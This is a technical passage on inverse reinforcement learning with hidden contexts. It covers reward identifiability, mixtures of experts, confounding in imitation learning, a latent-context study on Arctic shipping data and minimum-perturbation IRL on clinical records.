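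For a small illustration, suppose an agent can stay in its room or switch to the other one, with γ = 0.9. In one building switching always works, and in another it works half the time. Setting v to 0 in room A and 1 in room B gives a change to the reward that would go unnoticed in each building:

| Room and action | Unnoticed if switching always works | Unnoticed if switching works half the time |
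|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 |
| A, switch | −0.9 | −0.45 |
| B, stay | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, switch | 1 | 0.55 |

The columns differ, so this change would alter at least one expert's behaviour. The same is true of any v that is not constant. To leave every expert's behaviour unchanged, v₁ and v₂ must be equal because staying works the same way in both buildings, and v must then be the same in both rooms because switching works differently. The matrix has four columns and rank 3, as the theorem requires.

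If the transition probabilities are estimates, the rank alone can mislead, because a tiny error can make a rank-deficient matrix pass the rank test. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value to exceed ε√(2|A|) · max(γ₁, γ₂), where ε bounds the error in each transition matrix. In the two-room example, that singular value is about 0.042, so the requirement is met when ε is below about 0.023.

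Ordinary differences between environments or experts are often enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the rank of 35 required for identification. In a grid of 100 squares, demonstrations from two experts also identified the reward when the experts' moves went astray at different rates, or when they discounted future rewards differently.

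The theorem covers rewards that depend on the state and action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, potential-based shaping remains undetectable in every environment, however many experts the learner observes.

### Parts of the reward that no expert reveals

Some rewards cannot be identified even when the contexts are known. Rolland and colleagues call a state variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value, and not on the agent's actions or the other variables. The weather is usually exogenous. They prove that if the state contains such a variable, demonstrations from any number of experts cannot identify the reward up to an additive constant. For example, a bonus for every rainy step adds the same amount to the return from each action, so it never affects which action an expert chooses.

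A context is an extreme case of an exogenous variable, because it never changes during the episode. If a learner treats θ as part of the state and fits a reward r(s, a, θ), it can add a different constant to the reward in each context without changing the fit. Demonstrations can therefore show how drivers trade off speed and safety in winter and in summer, but not whether they enjoy winter less.

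The gap is harmless as long as the agent cannot influence the variable. Rolland and colleagues give a condition for this kind of transfer. Every reward that fits experts in two environments also yields an optimal policy in a third if and only if observing an expert in the third would not narrow the set of rewards further. In matrix terms, adding the third expert must raise the rank by exactly |S|.

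They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent. No number of experts was enough to identify the reward. After four experts who faced different wind distributions, further experts added nothing, but the learned reward gave the right policy under new winds. They also tested a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, with exogenous productivity. The rank was 552, below the 799 needed for identification, but the learned reward still transferred to a firm facing much larger productivity shocks. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and investment), the data determined all three weights exactly, because the learner could no longer add a bonus for high productivity alone.

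### One decision per episode, or two

The rank condition assumes that each expert's policy is known. If the episodes are unlabelled, the learner observes only a mixture of policies, and the variation that would have identified the reward can instead distort the estimate of it. The learner therefore has to separate the policies before comparing them.

It cannot do this from one decision per episode, as with the two kinds of driver earlier. Suppose both routes are always open and the demonstrators have opposite goals, so half always go left and half always go right. The record then looks exactly like that of a single expert who is indifferent between the routes, however many episodes it contains.

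With two decisions per episode, the demonstrations can distinguish the explanations. An indifferent expert produces left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right equally often, while the opposed experts produce only left-left and right-right. Noise weakens this pattern but doesn't remove it. If the opposed experts are Boltzmann experts and take their preferred route with probability 0.881, left-left and right-right each make up 39.5 percent of episodes, and left-right and right-left each make up 10.5 percent.

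Two decisions per driver show that the drivers differ, but not how. The pairs of decisions provide only two numbers, how often a driver goes left and how often a driver goes left twice. These can't determine the three unknowns in a mixture of two kinds of driver, which are the share of one kind and each kind's probability of going left. For example, the same pair frequencies would arise if 36.7 percent of drivers always went left and the rest did so 21 percent of the time. The majority would then prefer the right route more mildly, and the minority would never err.

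A third decision supplies the missing number. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the probabilities that one, two and three trips in an episode all go left. Here they are 0.5, 0.395 and 0.343. Each kind's probability x of going left is a root of x² − ux + w = 0, where u and w satisfy

m₂ = u m₁ − w

m₃ = u m₂ − w m₁

Solving these equations gives u = 1 and w = 0.105, so the roots are 0.881 and 0.119, and the shares follow from m₁. The rival explanation predicts a 37.3 percent chance of three left turns in a row, so with about 1,000 episodes the two explanations' predictions would differ by two standard errors.

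The calculation assumes that the trips within one driver's episode are independent, but habit breaks this assumption. A single kind of driver who picks the first route at random and then repeats the previous choice 79 percent of the time produces each pair of routes exactly as often as the opposed experts do. That driver would go left three times in a row in 31.2 percent of episodes, so a third trip rules out this particular habit. If drivers can have both habits and different goals, the learner needs longer episodes or must include the previous choice in the state.

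### The two-route task with an unknown prior

Now suppose that the left route is again sometimes closed, but the learner does not know how often.

The record contains two free frequencies: 8.8 percent of episodes go left and reach the goal, and 10.7 percent go left and stop at s₁. The remaining episodes all go right. The learner has three unknowns, which are P(open) and the probability of going left in each context. For any value of P(open) between 0.088 and 0.893, it can divide the two frequencies by the shares of open and closed episodes and find a reward that fits perfectly:

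| Assumed P(open) | r₁ − r₂ | R | Route when open | Route when closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (true) | 1.00 | 2.00 | left | right |
| 0.15 | 0.18 | 1.14 | left | right |
| 0.30 | −0.44 | 0.42 | right (wrong) | right |
| 0.50 | −0.77 | −0.12 | right (wrong) | right |
| 0.80 | −1.04 | −1.12 | right (wrong) | left (wrong) |

A learner that assumes P(open) = 0.5 infers that the expert dislikes s₁ and slightly dislikes the goal. Under that assumption, the expert would go left in only 17.6 percent of open episodes, which would suggest a strong aversion to s₁. The expert would also go left slightly more often when the route was closed than when it was open, so the goal appears to have a negative value. The inferred goal reward R is negative whenever the assumed P(open) exceeds 0.45, the share of left trips that reach the goal.

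Re-estimating P(open) along with the reward does not help. Starting from zero reward and a guess of 0.5, the expectation-maximisation loop fits the data perfectly after one round, at P(open) = 0.49, and stops there. Even when it starts from the true value of 0.1, it stops at 0.17, with r₁ − r₂ = 0.045 and R = 1.00. The likelihood is equally high at all these points, so the starting guess determines the estimate.

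However, the learner does not need the exact prior, because any assumed value below 0.176 gives the right route in both contexts. Rough outside knowledge, such as a maintenance log showing that the left route is usually closed, could be enough.

A second trip in the same context identifies the rewards and P(open) without such knowledge. Suppose that the expert returns to s₀ after each trip and that the left route stays open or closed throughout. If the first trip went left and reached the goal, the route is open, and the expert goes left again 88.1 percent of the time. If the first trip stopped at s₁, the route is closed, and the expert goes left again 11.9 percent of the time. These are the choice probabilities in the two contexts, so r₁ − r₂ = 1 and R = 2. The first trip goes left and reaches the goal in a fraction 0.088 of all episodes, and dividing this by 0.881 gives P(open) = 0.1. The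 learner that assumed 0.5 would have expected the expert to go left again in only 17.6 percent of those episodes, so its error would be obvious.

Two trips are enough here, whereas the drivers with opposite goals needed three, because the outcome of a left turn labels the episode.

### How much an episode must record

The same reasoning extends to more contexts. Econometricians model the hidden types in dynamic discrete choice, the problem that Arcidiacono and Miller's algorithm addresses, as a finite mixture. Whether they can separate the types depends on how many choices they observe from each person and on how differently the types behave.

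Suppose there are K contexts and each episode contains three trips that are independent once the context is fixed. Let the matrix A have a row for each possible record of one trip and a column for each context, so that each column lists the probabilities of the records in that context. Write p for the contexts' shares and c for their probabilities of going left on the third trip. The joint probabilities of the first two records form one matrix, and the same probabilities restricted to episodes whose third trip goes left form another:

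M = A diag(p) Aᵀ

M_left = A diag(p) diag(c) Aᵀ

If A is square and invertible and every context occurs, then

M_left M⁻¹ = A diag(c) A⁻¹

The eigenvalues of this product are the probabilities of going left in each context, and its eigenvectors, each scaled so that its entries sum to one, are the columns of A. The learner can compute the left-hand side from unlabelled data, so it recovers the behaviour in each context, though the contexts' names remain arbitrary.

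The argument works only if the contexts have different probabilities on the third trip. Otherwise some eigenvalues coincide and their eigenvectors are no longer unique. The first two trips must also each have at least K distinguishable records, and no context's behaviour may be a weighted combination of the others'. Trips with only two possible records can therefore separate only two contexts. In longer episodes, the learner can overcome this limit by treating several trips as one. For example, two left-or-right trips can contain zero, one or two left turns, which gives three distinguishable records. Five trips, grouped as two, two and one, can then separate three contexts. In general, K contexts require 2K − 1 such trips, since the mixture has 2K − 1 unknowns.

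Varied starting points can reduce the number of trips needed to infer the context, if they do not depend on the context and they affect route choice differently in different contexts. For example, drivers who dislike tolls and drivers who dislike hills may choose the same route from one suburb but different routes from another.

Separating the contexts gives the learner one policy for each, as Rolland and colleagues' theorem requires. The theorem then determines whether those policies identify a shared reward. Either step can fail even if the other succeeds. Demonstrations from two nearly identical environments may provide little information about the reward, even when perfectly separated. Two environments that would identify the reward also do not help if every episode is too short to tell them apart.

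### A tail light missing from the footage

So far, we have assumed that the learner knows what each action leads to in each context. Often it has to estimate this from the demonstrations, and then a hidden variable can mislead it about the effects of actions as well as the expert's goals. In causal inference, such a variable is called a confounder if it affects both an action and its outcome.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives an example based on drone footage of a motorway. A driver adjusts speed by watching the tail light of the car in front, but the footage does not show the light. Let U be 1 when the front car slows down, which happens half the time. Let X be 1 when the driver accelerates, and let Y be the resulting distance between the cars, coded as 0 or 1. The driver accelerates exactly when the front car is not slowing down,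 so X = 1 − U. Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. The reward is cY for some unknown positive c.

The driver always achieves Y = 1. Footage of accelerating drivers therefore shows Y = 1 every time, and so does footage of drivers who do not accelerate. Standard IRL uses these averages to predict what a policy would earn:

E_π[Y] = E[Y | X = 0] π(X = 0) + E[Y | X = 1] π(X = 1) = 1

A policy that always accelerates, regardless of the front car, gets Y = 1 only half the time, so it earns 0.5c while the expert driver earns c. Yet from the footage, every policy appears to match the expert, including this one, and more footage would only confirm that false prediction.

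The confounder causes this failure, since the same method works in a version without one. In that version, Y equals X, and the driver accelerates 90 percent of the time, failing to do so otherwise only because of random slips. Standard IRL correctly concludes that the agent should always accelerate, and the agent earns c, more than the driver's 0.9c.

In the confounded version, Bareinboim and colleagues assume that the learner already knows c is positive, so it misjudges the effect of accelerating, not the reward. But confounding would also prevent it from learning the sign of c. To the learner, both actions seem to guarantee Y = 1, so a driver would appear to have no reason to choose one over the other, whether they wanted a large distance, wanted a small one or had no preference. The even split between accelerating and not accelerating is consistent with all three possibilities.

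The two-route task has the same problem in a milder form when the learner estimates the transition probabilities from the demonstrations.

### What restores identification

The simplest remedy is to record the tail light, U. The learner can then compare actions taken when the light was in the same state, and copy the driver's response to it. More generally, the learner needs recorded variables that block every "backdoor path", meaning every causal connection between the action and the reward other than the action's own effects. In the example, the path runs from the action back to the tail light and then to the distance.

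Recording other variables may not help. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) includes an earlier version of the example in which the learner also sees the cars' speeds and positions. A policy that copied the driver's behaviour given those variables still earned 0.5, compared with the driver's 1, because speed and position did not reveal the light. For a single action, Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner who knows only the causal diagram and the recorded data can match the expert's performance in every compatible environment if and only if some set of recorded variables blocks all the backdoor paths. If the light influenced the driver but affected the reward only through the driver's action, speed and position would be enough to match the driver's performance.

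For an agent to match an expert who takes several actions, Bareinboim and colleagues require each action to meet one of two conditions. Either the recorded variables block the backdoor paths from that action, or the action no longer affects the reward once the later actions follow the learned policy. An agent that cannot copy an early decision can therefore still match the expert if a later decision makes up for it.

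IRL demands more than copying, because the learner must also predict how policies that nobody demonstrated would turn out. Bareinboim and colleagues show that it can do this with a minimal blocking set, one from which it cannot drop any variable. For a single action and a blocking set Z, the prediction is

P_π(y) = Σ_x,z P(y | x, z) P(z) π(x | z)

Giving a policy extra inputs can make its results impossible to predict. In one two-action example, the learner can predict the results of policies that use a variable Z₂ for the second decision. If the policies also use another recorded variable, Z₁, for the first decision, their results are no longer identifiable, because hidden causes link Z₁ to both Z₂ and the reward. A learner that uses every available measurement may therefore do worse than one that uses the causal diagram to choose its inputs.

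The tail-light example shows how large the error can be, but the average error was small in simulations. Bareinboim and colleagues also sampled 10,000 random models for each of four causal diagrams and compared ways of choosing inputs for behavioural cloning. The average gap from the expert's performance was about 0.04 to 0.05 percent when the inputs met the researchers' condition, and at most 0.27 percent otherwise.

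Latent inference is another remedy when the learner knows how each context works. In the tail-light example, suppose the learner knows the rule that produces Y from X and U. It can then work out U from every recorded pair. For example, if the driver did not accelerate and Y is 1, the front car must have been slowing down. The learner also knows that the other action would have given Y = 0, so it can conclude from the driver's choices that c is positive. It can do this with the same footage because it now has a model of each context from another source, such as a simulator, and does not have to estimate the effects of actions from confounded data.

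### Hidden noise that the expert cannot see

Latent inference assumes that the expert knows the context, but some hidden variables affect the expert's recorded actions without the expert knowing about them. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline ticket pricing. Staff set profit margins using seasonal patterns that are missing from the data, but the final price also depends on fluctuating operating costs that the staff do not know at the time. A learner that attributes all unexplained variation to the staff's knowledge would mistake price increases caused by high costs for deliberate choices.

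In their model, the recorded action is the expert's intended action plus noise:

aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜ) + εₜ

Here uₜ is what the expert sees and the learner does not, and the noise εₜ has mean zero. The noise also affects the states, so ordinary regression of actions on the trajectory's history hₜ gives a biased policy. Shao and colleagues assume that noise k steps apart is independent. The history up to k steps ago then says nothing about the current noise but still helps to predict the current state. This makes it an instrument, a variable that separates the expert's response from the noise. They look for a policy π_h that satisfies

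E[aₜ − π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

The solution is the expert's intended action averaged over the values of uₜ that are plausible given the history. The method identifies this policy but does not identify the hidden variable or infer a reward. It becomes less precise as k grows because older history predicts the current state less well.

If the noise lasts for the whole episode, no earlier part of the history is free of it, so an airline whose costs stayed high throughout the record would look the same as one that had chosen higher margins.

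## Testing whether a dataset needs a latent context

Behaviour in a real dataset almost always varies more than the recorded variables can explain. A hidden context could explain the extra variation, but so could noise, habit or an overly simple reward model. Inferring the context improved the learned reward in Vuorio and colleagues' experiment, but they had built the contexts into the environment, whereas someone with a new dataset doesn't know whether it contains any.

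### Three reward models for Arctic shipping

In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues tested PEMIRL on ships in the Canadian Arctic. PEMIRL infers a code from demonstrations and feeds it into the reward. The data come from position signals broadcast by 202 cargo ships and tankers, and cover 3,186 voyages from July to October in 2016 to 2024. The researchers divided the sea into hexagonal cells about 7 km wide, so each voyage is a series of moves between neighbouring cells. Twenty features describe each state. Five cover wind, waves and ice, six give the ship's position and the distance and direction to its goal, and nine are fixed facts about the ship.

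The models were trained on 134 ships, validated on 20 and tested on 41 others, so no model could score well by memorising a particular ship. PEMIRL inferred a code for each test ship from three of its voyages, which were excluded from every model's score.

The usual comparison is between PEMIRL and a linear reward that all ships share. But PEMIRL's reward is nonlinear and also depends on a context. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues therefore added a capacity-matched control, a version of AIRL with the same reward architecture, optimiser and training budget as PEMIRL but no context.

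| Model | Reward | Log-likelihood per move | Typical probability of the actual move | New agent reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-causal-entropy IRL | linear, shared | −1.76 | 17% | 17.5% |
| AIRL | nonlinear, shared | −1.49 | 22% | 59.1% |
| PEMIRL | nonlinear, one context per ship | −1.62 | 20% | 59.2% |
| Random valid moves | none | −1.90 | 15% | 8.9% |

The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the ship's actual next move. Its exponential, shown in the fourth column, is the geometric mean of those probabilities. The percentage gains in the paper compare these means. For example, exp(1.757 − 1.492) − 1 = 0.30, so the nonlinear reward made the actual moves 30 percent more likely than the linear one. Adding the context made them 12 percent less likely. The paper's headline figures, a gain of 50.9 percent and a loss of 16.5 percent,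 weight ships equally instead of moves.

Without the control, PEMIRL would have looked 15 percent better than the linear model, and the improvement might have been attributed to the context. Much of AIRL's advantage came from avoiding extreme failures. For the ship that the linear model predicted worst, AIRL raised the typical probability of the actual move from under 1 percent to 22 percent.

To test transfer, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues froze each reward and trained a new agent on it. The agents trained on the AIRL and PEMIRL rewards reached their goals equally often. The agent trained on the linear reward peaked at 38.5 percent of its goals, then fell to 17.5 percent as it learned to loiter in high-reward cells.

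The methods ranked differently on whole routes. Routes computed directly from the linear reward followed the real ones most closely, although they stopped short of the goal. Routes from AIRL and PEMIRL were 12 to 14 times too long. The context again made almost no difference.

### What the context had learned

A context can fail to help because the reward network ignores it, but PEMIRL's network used its code. Varying the code alone changed the reward 60 percent as much as varying the state and action did. However, the code mostly repeated information that the shared reward already received as inputs. A linear regression on the code explained 63 percent of the variance in the nine vessel features (R² = 0.63).

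The ships behaved differently, with ship identity explaining 33 percent of the variance in five measured traits of their voyages: straightness, turning, average speed, variation in speed and loitering. To find the source of the differences, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues divided each trait's variance between ships by its variance within ships. The ratio was 2.47 for average speed, 0.97 for variation in speed and at most 0.38 for the other traits. Grouping voyages by route instead of by ship raised the average ratio across all five traits from 0.83 to 2.45.

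They then analyzed 330 voyages on 82 routes, subtracting each route's average from its voyages. The overall ratio between ships fell from 1.03 to 0.23, and the ratio for speed from 3.66 to 0.44. They conclude that ships looked different mainly because they sailed different routes, and that sea ice explains much of the variation in speed.

But subtracting route averages can also remove real differences between ships. Suppose one route is sailed by only one ship, always at 10 knots, and a second route by only one other ship, always at 14. After the subtraction, neither ship differs from its route's average, whether the route or the captain determined the speed. The method can only find differences between ships that share a route, and with about four voyages per route, there may be few such ships.

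Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also removed the nine vessel features from the state. They had preregistered the hypothesis that a latent context might make up for the loss, but it did not. With every ship weighted equally, AIRL scored −1.383 and PEMIRL −1.566, so the context reduced the likelihood by about 17 percent. However, AIRL did slightly better without the vessel features than with them, which suggests that the context had little to replace. Hiding the goal would have been a harder test. The Arctic state always includes the distance and direction to the goal, but in the maze that Yu and colleagues used in 2019, the goal was hidden and AIRL did much worse than PEMIRL.

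The linear model got worse without the vessel features, doing no better than random moves. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues offer a proof that the model could not have used these features, because a reward that stays constant throughout a voyage cancels out of every choice. The proof fails for their model because voyages end at the goal, so a constant reward per step affects choices. The vessel features could therefore have made the predicted routes more direct for some ships than for others.

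AIRL also outperformed PEMIRL on a second dataset, of 3,223 voyages in the Gulf of St. Lawrence. The nonlinear reward performed 8.5 percent better than the linear one, but adding the context reduced performance by 12.8 percent, which put PEMIRL behind both. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues expected a smaller nonlinear gain here because they consider the region ice-free, although the data include the winter months, when the Gulf usually has some ice. The models also had no weather or ice features for this region, which alone could have reduced the gain. The experiment used only one random seed.

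### A diagnostic for other datasets

From these analyses, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues derive a procedure for deciding whether to add a latent context:

1. Measure a few traits of each demonstration, and compare the variation between demonstrators with the variation within them.
2. Identify which traits differ.
3. Repeat the comparison after controlling for recorded variables, such as the route and the environment.
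4. If the differences largely disappear, use a flexible shared reward as the main baseline. If they persist, try a latent context and compare it with a capacity-matched control.
5. If a latent-context model has been trained, check whether its code varies, whether the code affects the reward, and whether it merely reproduces recorded variables.

The first three steps require little computation because they involve no reward learning. But their result depends on how the researcher groups the demonstrations. Suppose that many drivers each make ten trips in the two-route task, and that the left route opens or closes independently for each trip. At P(open) = 0.1, every driver has about a 19.5 percent chance of going left on any given trip, so the drivers differ only by chance. A researcher who groups the trips by driver would therefore get a result that favors a shared reward. A context-blind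 learner would then infer a reward that sends the agent the wrong way whenever the left route is open.

The Arctic study and its diagnostic look for a context that stays with a demonstrator across episodes. A dynamics context, such as a closed road, often applies to only one episode.

### What the Arctic test could have missed

Average speed was the only trait that differed strongly between ships, but the model's actions did not include speed. If captains weigh fuel against time differently and adjust their speed to match, a context could capture this without improving the prediction of the next cell. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not settle whether latent information would help predict speed.

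The transfer test has a similar limitation because it measures only whether the ship reaches the goal. A ship that avoids ice and one that tolerates it can both get there, so a reward that doesn't capture this difference could still score well. The test also used only three random seeds. PEMIRL's transfer score had a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points across them, so PEMIRL and AIRL could differ by several points even though their scores were nearly tied.

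PEMIRL inferred each ship's code from its other voyages, so the code cannot capture a context specific to the current voyage, such as an urgent delivery. A comparison of imitation models weakly suggests that such contexts exist. A network given only the current state scored −1.26, while a recurrent network also given the voyage so far scored −0.82, which raises the typical probability of the actual move from 28 to 44 percent. Some of the gain probably comes from ships keeping to their heading, since the state does not include the previous move, but a hidden plan for the voyage would also make its earlier moves informative.

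Most seriously, PEMIRL failed a test in which a hidden context was known to exist. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues simulated ships with two styles, one preferring northern waters and the other southern. At the strongest setting, style explained 32 percent of the variance in behaviour, almost the same share as vessel identity explained in the real data, but AIRL still outperformed PEMIRL. Even a model given the true style labels gained only 0.031 in log-likelihood over a pooled imitation model, or about 3 percent, because the preference affected few individual moves.

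In another simulation, ships favoured different compass directions. Knowing the true style now improved the result by 0.133, or 14 percent, but PEMIRL again did worse than AIRL. Its codes distinguished the two styles no better than chance.

PEMIRL also scored 0.093 below AIRL in the simulation with no styles to find, so much of its 0.128 deficit on the real voyages could come from training the extra components. Although these simulations used one seed and ten test ships, they make the Arctic study weak evidence that the real ships had no hidden preferences, because PEMIRL failed to find such preferences when the simulated ships had them. The study is still good evidence that adding PEMIRL's context did not help with this dataset.

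The implementation also affected the results. Yu and colleagues' original PEMIRL code had the best likelihood of any reward-learning method in the study, at −1.29, but new agents trained on its reward reached the goal in an average of 35 percent of attempts, with a standard deviation of 24 points across seeds. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues warn against crediting the likelihood to the context, because the original objective also trains the policy to imitate the expert directly. The standard form of AIRL, which separates the reward from shaping and has no context, scored −1.43 and reached the goal in 80.9 percent of attempts.

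### The smallest change that explains each trajectory

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues measure how much information a dataset may leave out. Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL (MP-IRL), assumes that the experts acted almost optimally and calculates how much the reward would have to vary between trajectories to explain every choice. It is meant for variables that nobody recorded, whereas *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) handles trajectories that are partly missing, for instance because a GPS signal dropped out.

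Let xₙₜ and aₙₜ be the recorded state and the action at step t of trajectory n. A vector zₙ stands for everything relevant that the expert knew and the record omits. MP-IRL solves

minimise Σₙ ‖zₙ‖ subject to Σₙ,ₜ d(aₙₜ, π(xₙₜ, zₙ)) ≤ ζ

where π is the optimal policy under the learned reward, d measures how badly this policy predicts the expert's action, and ζ is the total error allowed. When every zₙ is zero, this is ordinary IRL on the recorded variables. If experts acted differently in the same recorded state, ordinary IRL cannot predict all their actions, so a small enough ζ requires some of the zₙ to be nonzero.

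The size of zₙ would mean nothing if the reward could multiply it by an arbitrary factor. A network could make zₙ a thousand times smaller and its effect a thousand times stronger. Benac and colleagues therefore fix how it enters the reward:

r(x, a, zₙ) = r̄(x, a) + Σₖ exp(−‖x − μₖ‖²/2σ²) zₙ,ₖ,ₐ

All trajectories share the base reward r̄, a neural network. Each coefficient zₙ,ₖ,ₐ raises or lowers the reward of action a near the point μₖ, and its effect fades with distance at a rate set by σ. The size of zₙ is the sum of its coefficients' absolute values. It is counted once per trajectory, no matter how many decisions zₙ influences.

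The algorithm first runs ordinary IRL with every zₙ set to zero. It then freezes the base reward and fits a zₙ for each trajectory. Penalties push unneeded coefficients towards zero and keep the long-run values close to satisfying the Bellman equation. Another penalty keeps the model's long-run values at zₙ = 0 close to those from the first stage, so any better fit has to come from the perturbations.

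Freezing the base reward means that the result may not be the true minimum. In the two-route task at P(open) = 0.1, ordinary IRL makes going left worth 0.708 less than going right. If the model must give every actual choice a probability of at least 95 percent, then at α = 0.5 the chosen route must be worth at least 1.47 more than the other. Each left trip therefore needs a perturbation of 2.18 and each right trip one of 0.76, for an average of 1.04. If the base reward could change as well, it could favour the right route by 1.47. Only left trips would then need a perturbation, and the average would be 0.58.

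### One hidden variable or two

Benac and colleagues tested MP-IRL on navigation tasks, intensive-care records and a simulator of brain tumour treatment. The accuracies below are the percentage of the expert's actions that each method predicted correctly. For navigation, they cover only the regions where the hidden variables matter.

| Task | Recorded or hidden information | Ordinary IRL | MP-IRL | Average size of zₙ |
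|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one decision | one hidden variable | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two decisions | one hidden variable controls both | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two decisions | a separate hidden variable for each | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Tumour treatment | all features but one | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
| Tumour treatment | time and two tissue measurements | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
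| Tumour treatment | time only | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | all recorded features | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | time and weak predictors | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | time only | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

In the navigation tasks, the agent enters a central square and then goes left or right, depending on a hidden variable. In the two-decision versions, a portal on either side takes it to the top of the map, where it chooses left or right again. If each decision has its own hidden variable, all four combinations of left and right occur, not only left-left and right-right.

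The perturbations were about the same size when one hidden variable controlled one decision as when it controlled two, and more than twice as large when there were two hidden variables. Benac and colleagues conclude that the size reflects the amount of missing information. But the formula penalizes changes to the reward, and those changes must explain the same two choices in a left-left trajectory in both two-decision tasks. If each coefficient affected only one decision region, that trajectory would receive the same penalty in both tasks.

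The saving with one variable must therefore come from another part of the method. A single coefficient with a wide enough reach could favour "left" in both regions. The network that computes long-run values also receives zₙ as an input, so it could learn that a perturbation for the first decision predicts the second. If the hidden variable had made the expert go left and then right, a wide coefficient would not have helped. So the measured size may depend both on how much information a hidden variable carries and on how it affects the actions.

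### Clinicians' decisions in intensive care

The intensive-care data come from 1,684 stays by patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, clinicians could give a vasopressor, intravenous fluid, both or neither. Compared with using time alone, adding weakly predictive measurements barely changed the size of the perturbations, while adding all the recorded features reduced it by more than half. A useful measure of missing information should behave this way, since irrelevant variables should make little difference. In the tumour simulator, the perturbations also grew as Benac and colleagues hid more features. The perturbations were largest around the months where ordinary IRL made the most mistakes.

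The increase in accuracy to about 90 percent is less informative. With 30 points μₖ and four actions, each stay has 120 adjustable coefficients but, on average, only about 59 recorded decisions. The penalties keep many coefficients near zero, but the model is still flexible enough to fit accidental choices. It is also tested on the same decisions used to fit zₙ. This makes it unfair to compare its accuracy, as Benac and colleagues do, with the 50 to 60 percent that earlier methods achieved without a separate adjustment for each stay. They also used only one set of demonstrations per experiment and reported no error bars.

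### How to read a large or small perturbation

Benac and colleagues sensibly suggest treating a large perturbation as a reason to collect better data or to be cautious about later analyses. But a large perturbation does not establish that the experts had hidden information. A careless driver in the two-route task might know nothing about the road and go left on 19.5 percent of trips by chance. If the learner makes the same assumptions as before, MP-IRL again gives an average of 1.04. This result depends on the assumption that experts choose well, which MP-IRL cannot check from one decision per episode.

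Like the learned rewards in the two-route task, the size is proportional to the temperature α, so Benac and colleagues fix α at 0.3 in every experiment. At that temperature, raising the probability of an action from 50 to 95 percent takes a difference of 0.88, so a size of 5.63 is enough for about six such changes per stay. Whether that is a lot depends on how many decisions the stay contains and how predictable they already were. Comparing sizes is most useful when the demonstrations are the same and only the recorded variables differ, as in the intensive-care experiments.

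A small perturbation means that the recorded variables explain most of the choices. Benac and colleagues say this supports more confidence in using the data to evaluate or train policies. However, a context can be important even if it affects few of the recorded choices. Suppose the expert in the two-route task rarely errs, with α = 0.1, and the left route is open in 1 percent of episodes. The average perturbation would be below 0.01, but a context-blind learner would still infer a reward that sends the agent right when the left route is open and going left is better.

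### Differences between drivers, between trips and by chance

The Arctic comparison and MP-IRL respond to different sources of variation. The cases below assume one trip per episode:

| Cause of the variation | Gain from a context inferred from the driver's other trips | Size of the perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers have different lasting preferences | yes, if the model learns them | large |
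| The left route opens or closes for each trip | none | large |
| Drivers are careless and have no hidden information | none | large |
| A reliable driver rarely finds the left route open | none | small |

In the Arctic comparison, a context has to improve predictions of voyages that the model did not use to infer it. This protects against mistaking chance differences for preferences, but it misses contexts that last for only one episode. MP-IRL fits each trajectory separately, so it responds to those contexts and to noise. If a dataset has large perturbations but a context for each demonstrator does not improve predictions, the researcher still has to determine whether the perturbations come from episode-specific contexts or from noise.

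Repeated decisions from the same recorded state can help with this test. If a driver sometimes turns left and sometimes right from that state, one perturbation cannot explain both choices. MP-IRL could not remove the resulting errors, which would suggest noise or something that changed during the episode. This check is weaker when the state includes the time, as in the hospital data, because different coefficients can then explain choices made at different hours.

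### Using outcomes to tell knowledge from noise

Outcomes help distinguish demonstrators who see the context from those who don't, even when their choices look the same. In the two-route task at P(open) = 0.1, a careless driver who cannot see the context could go left as often as the informed expert, but would reach the goal on only 10 percent of those trips, compared with 45 percent for the expert.

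*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) uses outcomes to test whether experts making predictions know something the record omits. Its test, ExpertTest, pairs cases with the same or similar recorded features and randomly swaps the experts' predictions within pairs. If the experts used only the recorded features and some noise, the swapped predictions should match the outcomes about as well as the originals. The test repeats the swapping many times and calculates how often the swapped predictions do at least as well as the originals.

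Alur and colleagues applied this test to 3,617 emergency-room patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. They treated a decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment, die or return to hospital within 30 days. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for the nine inputs to a standard risk score, swapping the two decisions made the predictions worse in 42 pairs and better in 2, which is strong evidence that the physicians used information missing from those inputs. Even with this information, their predictions were less accurate overall than a simple cut-off on the score, which was right for 79 percent of patients, compared with 55 percent for the physicians. The physicians admitted most patients and missed very few serious cases.

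Alur and colleagues caution that their test does not account for decisions that affect the outcome, as they normally do in IRL. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, adapts the test to interventions by looking for a relationship between advisers' actions and students' later outcomes that the recorded data cannot explain. But an action can also be related to an outcome simply because it works. In the two-route task, right trips always reach the goal, even if the driver knows nothing about the left route. The learner can distinguish this effect from the driver's knowledge because it knows how often an uninformed left trip would succeed.

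## Hidden context in preference comparisons

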